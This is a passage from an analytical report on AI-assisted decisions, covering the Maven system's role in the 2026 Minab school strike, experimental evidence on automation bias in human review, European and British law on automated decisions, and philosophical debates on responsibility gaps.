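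Shabibi's claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm is better supported. Manson reports that the early models' accuracy was below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10 per cent, which gives little reason to expect a reduction, though those figures are not specifically about Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. But the Somalia figures are so rough that they could hide a modest improvement as easily as a modest harm. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, and these figures neither confirm nor refute that.

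### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had hit the school with two cruise missiles, killing 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of directing an attack against a civilian object.

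Other counts are higher. An NPR report that Michigan Public carried in March gave at least 165 dead, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180. The mission's figure comes from a formal inquiry, but a separate UN communication in July cited at least 168. An Associated Press reconstruction, published that month in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that there was still no complete list of the dead.

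The preliminary finding of a US military investigation, reported in March, was that the United States was responsible. Trump said months later that he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

### A record years out of date

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of the compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's study of satellite images, which dates the wall between the school and the base to sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to Just Security, the site also lost its watchtowers in those years and gained three entrances for the public, markings for a sports pitch,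 and blue and pink paint on its walls. The school had a website or other online presence for years.

*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of Bloomberg's September investigation, reports that images from 2018 showed the bright walls and a football pitch, and that an American intelligence analyst recorded the changes in 2019. But the analyst's system was not connected to the main military intelligence database. At the time of the strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled the building as part of the base. Just Security reports that Central Command officers prepared coordinates from this data without checking it against current images or intelligence.

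According to The Decoder, when Bloomberg asked the agency about the flaws in its databases and the delay in replacing them, a spokesperson did not address either directly and instead cited the thorough work of its analysts. At least one analyst had done thorough work, but the officers who needed it never saw it.

Some officers did know that the target list as a whole was old. Three sources told CNN that senior military officials received messages saying that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) recounts that commanders added the targets to the strike list anyway, shortly before the attack. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that CNN's sources thought this had directly contributed to the strike. The sources described a general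 warning about old data, not a warning that this building was a school. A general warning is easier to ignore, but this one applied to far more people than the children in Minab.

Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also sharply cut back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, Michigan Public reports. Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. A specialist might have missed the school too, but looking for schools near military targets was a large part of the job. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, as the laws of war require.

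### What Maven recommended

People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to EconoTimes's summary of their account, Maven then proposed it as a target for the opening day of the war. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. By the same account, some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and some expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

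Palantir says it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. It also says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both statements can be true even though the staff's mistake still matters. If officers believed that Maven checked whether records were current, and Palantir thought this was the military's job, then nobody was checking. When a system shows a recommendation on a polished screen beside live feeds from many sensors, people can easily assume that somebody has confirmed it.

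Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or launched the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is almost certainly right, since American policy calls for human judgement over the use of force and Pentagon officials say commanders decide on every strike. But that does not show whether the person had time to do more than approve what the software proposed.

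### Claude's part

Maven also used Claude, Anthropic's language model. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, the Oman Observer's republication of a March New York Times article, reported that Claude worked with the Maven Smart System and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets. A point of interest is a place that may deserve attention, so identifying one is still a step toward a target list.

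The strike came days after a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Lawfare notes that the timing prompted speculation about Claude's share of the blame. No public evidence shows that Claude selected the school or overlooked signs that it was a school.

Besides Claude, the military used Grok, a rival language model, within Maven for operations against Iran, according to a government legal brief reported in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

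### The unpublished investigation

Outsiders still have to rely on anonymous officials for most of this. An investigation independent of Central Command delivered its findings to the command in April, according to CNN's reporting in Egypt Independent. An official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. In May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end". Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

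In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. By 23 October, the Pentagon had neither published the findings nor announced a release date, according to EconoTimes.

### Machine error or human neglect

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to ordinary human error in war. Semafor's sources also blamed people. Strong evidence supports this view. The building's label was already wrong years before the war, and Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. An officer using the same record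 and a paper map could have made the same mistake.

No public evidence shows that a vision model misclassified the school as barracks, so in that narrow sense the strike was not a machine error. But the officials who said in March that the technology was not at fault spoke before the full investigation. Bloomberg's sources in September had been involved in the internal review, and they described excessive trust in Maven. Their account deserves more weight, although they too are anonymous and may have wanted to shift blame away from colleagues.

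Speed matters even if the software adds no errors of its own. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of the records in the database describe buildings that have since changed use. On average, there would be about one such building for every two lists of 50 targets. A list of 1,000, roughly the number The Decoder reports for the first day of the war, would contain about ten. To keep the number of mistaken strikes the same, the military would have had to check each record much more carefully than before. According to Bloomberg, it spent less time on the lists and had fewer specialists to review them.

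The failure to update and check the data best explains how the school got onto the target list, and haste and misplaced trust in Maven help to explain why it stayed there. Lawfare argues that the problem was the Pentagon's deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not that process included AI. This seems right about the cause, but it somewhat understates the software's role, because much of that process had come to take place in Maven. If Maven had displayed the age of each record beside the recommendation, for example, someone might have looked again.

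The published findings could show how much Maven mattered. They would need to cover whether Maven relied only on the database label or also analysed images of the site, how long anyone spent reviewing the target, and how many other targets on the list had outdated records. If officers had spent hours reviewing this target and still approved it, the case against Maven would be weak.

### More AI to check the targets

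Central Command responded partly by giving software a larger role. The command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. This is in effect the check that some staff had thought Maven was already doing in February. Central Command also tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets before a strike, and now uses more open-source (publicly available) intelligence.

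Checking open sources may be the most valuable of these changes. A model that checks a target against the same faulty database will repeat the error, but a public map or a school's web page can reveal it. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and having a person investigate any mismatch.

Checking targets is also a safer job for an imperfect model than proposing them. Suppose that ten of 1,000 targets are really civilian sites, and that the model flags eight of them along with 5 per cent of the other 990. Analysts would have to examine about 58 flagged targets. Only about one flag in seven would be correct, but a false alarm means a delay while analysts look at the photographs again. The two civilian sites the model missed are a harder problem, because officers may take the absence of a flag as proof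 that a target is safe to attack and examine it less carefully than they would have without the check.

Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence will cause deadly mistakes. Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. If an analyst removes a school from one strike list and nobody changes the record, the building will still have its old label when the next list is drawn up from the same data.

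## Whether human review catches the machine's errors

A person could have stopped many of the errors described so far. Officers approved the strike on the school in Minab, caseworkers decided every flagged childcare claim in the Netherlands, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel in Tempe. Organisations that delegate decisions usually promise human review, and much of the law on automated decisions relies on that promise. Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer can tell the machine's wrong answers from its right ones, which people in many experiments could not do.

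### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons, which the team converted to a common scale of standard deviations.

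On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, by 0.23 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39). On the outcomes the researchers measured, it would therefore have been better on average to leave the task to the better one alone. But an organisation would have to find out which one that was, and few test both.

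Results varied around this average depending on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54. Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone in tasks that required a choice between fixed options. They seemed to do better in creative tasks such as writing, but that result comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

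Results varied widely between experiments, and most of the tasks were artificial. The AI systems were also much weaker than those of late 2026. If the pattern holds, better systems will make review less useful, because reviewers will outperform them at fewer tasks.

### When overruling the machine helps

One of the pooled experiments shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

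Some arithmetic shows how good they have to be. Suppose a machine gives the right answer in a share a of yes-or-no cases. A reviewer overrules a share c of its wrong answers and a share d of its right ones. Accuracy after review is

a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × c.

This is higher than a only if c/d is greater than a/(1 − a). If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. The table gives invented results for 1,000 cases.

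| | Machine alone | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty reviewer | 90% | 40 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 85.0% |
| Careful reviewer | 90% | 40 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 92.2% |
| Careful reviewer, better machine | 99% | 4 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97.4% |

Both reviewers catch 40 per cent of the machine's errors. The hasty reviewer also overrules 10 per cent of the machine's right answers, which lowers overall accuracy. The careful reviewer overrules only 2 per cent of them and raises accuracy, but makes a more accurate machine worse. A review that helped when a system was new can therefore reduce accuracy after an upgrade.

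The hasty reviewer also overrules the machine more than twice as often, 130 times compared with 58, so a high override rate is poor evidence that review works.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If the reviewer can only cancel an arrest or an air strike, review may be worth having even if it lowers overall accuracy, because each correction spares an innocent person.

### Radiologists with misleading advice

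Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists would notice bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

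| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly, suggestion right | Graded correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the right grade less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment was deliberately harsh, because the advice was always right at first and then wrong in 30 per cent of cases. A wrong grade also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. The figures therefore don't measure how often radiologists make mistakes in a clinic, but they show that experts can adopt a wrong answer to a question they usually get right.

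*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives a more hopeful result for experts. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, in 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent unremarkable without the AI but only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study may have missed some effect on experts.

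### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a military task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer.

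People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a little, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

Changing an answer to match the program's isn't always a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds without time pressure, barely better than guessing. Someone who can hardly tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow a program described as extensively tested.

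Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for the cadets' better practice scores. The cadets had also taken courses on AI, but the study can't show that this training made the difference, because they differed from the public in many other ways and did the task three years later.

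Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure looks inflated. The study counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers. Its 516 cadet trials are also close to the 519 expected if it included every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent). If so, a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it was counted as rejecting correct advice.

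### Green's case against review rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human review can do harm. Green examined 41 laws and policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word.

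Green cites evidence that people are poor at catching a machine's errors. Police in London, for example, overestimated threefold how often matches from a live facial recognition system were correct. American judges given risk scores often overrule recommendations to release defendants. Green argues that requiring human review makes a flawed system politically acceptable without fixing it. In Green's view, if officials don't trust an algorithm to decide without frequent corrections, they should improve it or stop using it.

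The rule also shifts blame from agencies to their staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. An agency can praise an algorithm as more objective than its staff, then cite the same staff as the safeguard when critics object.

Later experiments support Green on discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's account of the study, adds that the fair AI reduced gender bias, but the professionals' own prejudices still influenced their decisions. They probably couldn't have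 done much better case by case, because discrimination is a pattern across many applicants, and a reviewer who sees one application at a time may have no way to notice it.

The best reply to Green is that many of the experiments used people and tasks that don't represent real oversight. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Five of the nine gave online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, tasks in which they had no stake. Where experts did tasks that matched their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise notes that the evidence comes mostly from artificial checking exercises. Green also cites an exception, an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania,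 overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Human review can be worthwhile even when the reviewed decisions are less accurate than the machine's own. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI clearly outperformed people alone, which is the relevant comparison for a court or hospital that would never let the machine decide by itself. A reviewer can also notice that a decision would be lawful but cruel, and experiments that count correct answers don't measure this.

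This reply weakens Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms, though Dratsch's radiologists were experts too. It does much less to weaken Green's resulting proposal. Before agencies use an algorithm, Green wants them to publish evidence that their form of review works and to win public approval. If some reviewers are good and others are useless, there is more reason to find out which kind an agency has.

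### What European and British law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, an organisation could avoid the restriction by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer recommends. Green reports that European regulators have said such token review doesn't count. However, outsiders can rarely tell how much thought the employee gave a decision.

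The SCHUFA judgment partly closed this loophole, since a score on which the lender "draws strongly" now counts as the decision, even if a person signs the refusal. The law firm Bristows points out in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the scoring agency must comply as well as the lender. But somebody still has to show how heavily the lender relies on the score.

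The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees privacy in EU institutions. Its report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is acting autonomously and apply safeguards to match. Police in Durham, England, used a program that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the rating, so under this presumption the police would have had to treat the program as the decision-maker. The report offers the presumption as good practice, not as an interpretation of the law.

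Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further than Article 22 by regulating the review itself. Developers must design high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes helping reviewers stay aware of automation bias and letting them disregard or reverse the output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the oversight must protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, which makes its failures harder to prove. A wrong diagnosis eventually comes to light, but people can disagree about whether a hiring decision was fair, and when they do, it is hard to show that the machine misled the reviewer.

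Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, Leaseurope reports.

Britain now allows more automation. Its *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that have applied since 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may leave most kinds of significant decision entirely to a machine if it tells people about the decisions and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive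 data, such as health records.

The act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature shouldn't be enough to avoid the safeguards. It doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can specify what counts. The test is much weaker for the intelligence services. The restrictions don't apply if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" the decision, even if no one uses that opportunity.

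Review after the fact also depends on people asking for it. Very few of the Dutch claimants whom the benefits model selected filed an objection, and there is little reason to expect more objections from British applicants who don't know why a computer refused them.

### Reviews that work better

One improvement is to have people judge the case before they see the machine's answer. Green cites experiments in which this helped, and in the Swedish breast screening trial, people judged each case before seeing the software's marks. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice.

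The method beat the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and a person decides, on all ten data sets tested. The improvement ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and averaged about 4.5. The data sets contained more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks from detecting skin cancer to spotting fake videos.

The gain comes from the disagreements.

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | Final answer right, AI as adviser | Final answer right, second person decides |
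|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who had already made up their minds mostly stuck to their answer, even when the AI was right. A second person had no earlier answer to defend. Using the second person gains 37 points when the AI is right (first row) and loses 33 when it is wrong (second row). At those rates, the method helps only if the AI is right in more than about 47 per cent of disagreements (33 ÷ 70), so it is a poor choice for a weak system. It also did badly at spotting fake hotel reviews, where people were little better than chance.

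The method needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues simulated it by recombining answers from earlier experiments, so it still needs a trial in a real workplace. When the first person and the AI make the same mistake, no second person checks the case. That is a serious weakness if both use the same faulty record, such as the outdated one for the Minab school.

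For decisions with serious consequences, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that at least two people review each case independently. Suppose the careful reviewer in the earlier example gets an equally careful colleague, and either can overrule the machine. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will catch 64 per cent of its errors instead of 40. They will also overturn twice as many right answers, so accuracy rises only from 92.2 to 92.8 per cent. A second reviewer is therefore most valuable where the machine's errors do much more harm than unnecessary overrides. That benefit may disappear if the colleague can see the first approval and trusts it.

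Reviewers also need time. The checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during review, and breaks after demanding decisions. With a workload limit, an organisation that wants more decisions has to hire more reviewers instead of giving each case less attention. An Israeli officer said reviews of Lavender's targets took about 20 seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

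An organisation can test whether reviewers notice mistakes by planting some. An airport could add an image of a weapon to a bag's X-ray and see whether the screener stops the bag. The checklist recommends running such tests regularly, as long as they harm nobody, and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond. Planting errors also gives reviewers more mistakes to find, which may help with the boredom that Bainbridge described.

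The results give the share of wrong answers that a reviewer catches, which is one of the numbers in the formula above. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 45 and 74 per cent. The organisation can estimate the other number, the share of right answers that the reviewer makes wrong, by having experts recheck a sample of ordinary cases. Planted errors need to resemble real ones, because reviewers might catch every misspelled name and still miss that a phone has a new owner.

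Reviewers who find a fault also need the power to act on it. According to the EDPS, England's exams regulator used an algorithm in 2020 that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and an external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. Under the checklist, reviewers could halt an entire system without risking punishment when they suspect a general fault, and a system that needs frequent correction to avoid harm shouldn't be used until its developers have fixed it.

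## Who answers for the decision, and which decisions should stay with people

Even good human review will miss some errors, and the people harmed can object on different grounds. Suppose a benefits office uses software to accuse a woman of fraud. She might say that she is innocent, so the decision was wrong. She might say that nobody will answer for it, because the caseworker blames the software and the supplier blames the data. Or she might say that a machine should not have been used to accuse her, which she could say even if she were guilty. A more accurate model would lead to fewer wrong accusations, but it would not give her someone to hold to account or make the procedure legitimate.

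### Machines that keep learning

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the idea that responsibility requires control. People are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. For ordinary machines, this rule usually makes clear who is to blame. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. By specifying how a machine will behave, the maker gives the user control of it and therefore responsibility for it.

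A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The programmers didn't choose this behaviour, because the lift had changed its own settings. They also couldn't have prevented all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

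Matthias describes programmers losing control in stages. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and correct any mistake, but one who trains a neural network can discover what it has learned only by testing it. If the network keeps learning, the test results go out of date. If the machine also works far from its maker, nobody may notice a fault in time to intervene. In the end, no one has enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic.

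The argument is weaker for systems that stop learning before release, such as the Epic sepsis model, because developers can test the version that people will use. In reply to a similar point, Matthias says that statistics are no guarantee against a particular error. But people can be responsible for accepting a risk without knowing who will suffer from it. If an agency runs a model with a false alarm rate of 2 per cent on 100,000 honest claimants, it can expect to flag about 2,000 of them. The agency can decide whether a flag leads to a phone call or a frozen payment, even though it doesn't know in advance which claimants will be wrongly flagged.

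Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, although liability is easier to settle. A legislature can't make anyone deserve moral blame, but it can order someone to pay without finding anyone at fault, as Britain did when it required insurers to compensate the victims of self-driving cars.

### Sparrow's robot bomber

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow uses the problem to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime.

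Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home, because a system that learns from experience will do things its programmers never intended. The programmers may also have warned the military that the system could attack the wrong targets. The commanding officer is more plausible to blame, since officers who fire artillery accept that some shells will land off target. But artillery doesn't choose its targets, and Sparrow argues that the more a machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer.

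He adds that killing in war is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for it. Otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin, and their relatives can't learn who decided to kill them and why. He concludes that armies should not use weapons that leave nobody responsible. An army could hold the officer responsible anyway, but that would be unjust. Sparrow did not object on these grounds to the weapons of 2007, which he thought were still comparable to other long-range weapons.

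His closest comparison is with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be fully responsible. Yet recruiting children under 15 to fight is a war crime. The International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of it in 2012, and the conviction did not depend on who was to blame for each shot the children fired. An officer could likewise be held responsible for releasing a weapon that nobody could control.

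Sparrow expected that having a human approve each attack would avoid the problem only for a while, because battles are getting faster and enemies can jam communications. He also saw that approval might not be enough, because if a pilot relies on software to tell friend from foe and the software is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible. This example is closer to the situation of the officers who used Lavender and Maven than the robot bomber is.

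### Finding someone to answer

Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that commanders have the control needed for responsibility, because a commander who decides whether to deploy a weapon has some control over whether it does harm, even if the machine picks the target. Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects the idea that a machine could make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. He argues that the machine can bear the blame if it is an agent, and that otherwise the blame belongs to the people whose earlier decisions it carries out.

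Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the robots do. Punishing this volunteer would be less unfair than punishing an officer who had no choice. A defence minister who signed such a promise would also have a strong reason to ask about test results. But the promise would mean little unless the penalty was fixed in advance, since politicians often take full responsibility and stay in office.

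Institutions can answer in ways that individuals can't. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and Australia paid compensation for Robodebt. An agency can also publish its records and change its rules, whether or not any employee deserves blame. But the agency usually holds the evidence. As long as the Pentagon's investigation of the Minab strike stays secret, the public can't tell whether anyone was to blame.

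Some philosophers doubt that these gaps matter much. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks defenders of the idea to explain more clearly when gaps occur and why they are bad. Societies already accept accidents that are nobody's fault. Suppose human drivers killed 100 people a year and someone was to blame for every death, while driverless cars would kill 20 people with nobody to blame. Few people would choose 80 more deaths a year so that someone could be blamed.

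John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some gaps are welcome. If two patients need the last ventilator, whoever chooses between them may feel guilty either way, and letting a machine choose could spare them that burden. This is plausible when both options are terrible, but dangerous when the burden is what makes people hesitate. An Israeli officer said that Lavender's coldness made the killing easier. Danaher also warned in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people who want someone to punish may find a scapegoat, much like the person in Elish's moral crumple zone.

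True responsibility gaps are probably rarer than this literature suggests. A gap as Matthias describes it requires a harm that nobody could reasonably have anticipated or prevented. Elaine Herzberg's death, the Robodebt demands and the bombing of family homes in Gaza don't fit that description, because people had chosen the braking delay, the averaging of incomes and the permitted number of civilian deaths. The harder task in these cases was getting the evidence and holding those people accountable.

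### Rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher argues that algorithms threaten the legitimacy of public decisions even when the decisions are good. He adapts an argument against rule by experts. Suppose some political questions have right answers, and a small group is better at finding them. If that group decided, everyone else would have to obey people whose expertise they couldn't check. Citizens can reasonably object to this even if the experts are usually right, because people should be able to understand and take part in a legitimate procedure. The objection is stronger against algorithms, since even their designers may be unable to follow the reasoning.

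Danaher considers two responses. A society could keep algorithms out of public decisions, but it would lose whatever improvements they bring. Or it could use them and try to preserve human participation, for instance through review or more understandable models. Danaher doubts that either response would work without sacrificing other things people value.

Some accepted institutions also fall short of this standard. American juries usually give no reasons for their verdicts, and nobody can inspect a judge's mind. But courts choose jurors from the public, and judges must generally give reasons that a higher court can reject. A secret risk score offers neither check. Publishing the formula and letting people contest its results would answer much of Danaher's objection, though this is easier for a short checklist than for a large neural network.

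### Decisions that need a reason

Robbins (2021) suggests in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* that, beyond accusations of fraud, the decisions needing an explanation are value judgements with serious moral consequences, such as whether to watch, detain or shoot someone suspected of terrorism. People should keep these decisions when nobody can see a machine's reasons.

In his interview with Delta, Robbins compares two kinds of camera software. One reports that a person is loitering, which could mean wandering around the same two-metre area for more than two minutes, and anyone can check that against the recording. The other reports that a person is "suspicious", which is a judgement, and Robbins argues that nobody can measure how well the software makes it.

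A common remedy is to make the software explain its decisions. Robbins objects that if people already know which considerations would justify a decision, they don't need machine learning to make it. This goes too far, because a court may know that age and previous convictions are acceptable considerations and still need past data to decide how much each should count. The Public Safety Assessment works this way, and a defendant can see every factor. Robbins's objection is much stronger against systems that find their own warning signs among thousands of features.

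People are also sometimes owed a reason for a decision, even when its result can be checked. Whether a claimant lied is a question of fact, but the claimant deserves to know the grounds for the accusation before losing any money. Delegating part of the reading of a scan seems much easier to justify, because a biopsy can settle whether a shadow is cancer and the patient is not accused of anything.

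For the tasks that machines may do, Robbins recommends "envelopment", which means restricting a system to conditions in which it can work, for example by keeping a robotaxi on streets that its operator has mapped. The system's operators should disclose its training data, expected inputs, possible outputs, purpose and limits of use.

### Huq's doubts about a human decision

European law gives people a limited right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq examines the main arguments for such a right, including accuracy, the chance to take part and hear reasons, treatment as an individual, and wider effects on society. He finds that none justifies a general right to a human decision. People can also be inaccurate and hard to understand, and an agency can provide a hearing even when a machine makes the original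 decision.

Huq would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In the usual statistical sense, a model that predicts reoffending is calibrated if about 30 per cent of the people who score 0.3 go on to reoffend, and likewise for other scores. The Dutch scandal supports Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision, since every family whose claim the model selected got one.

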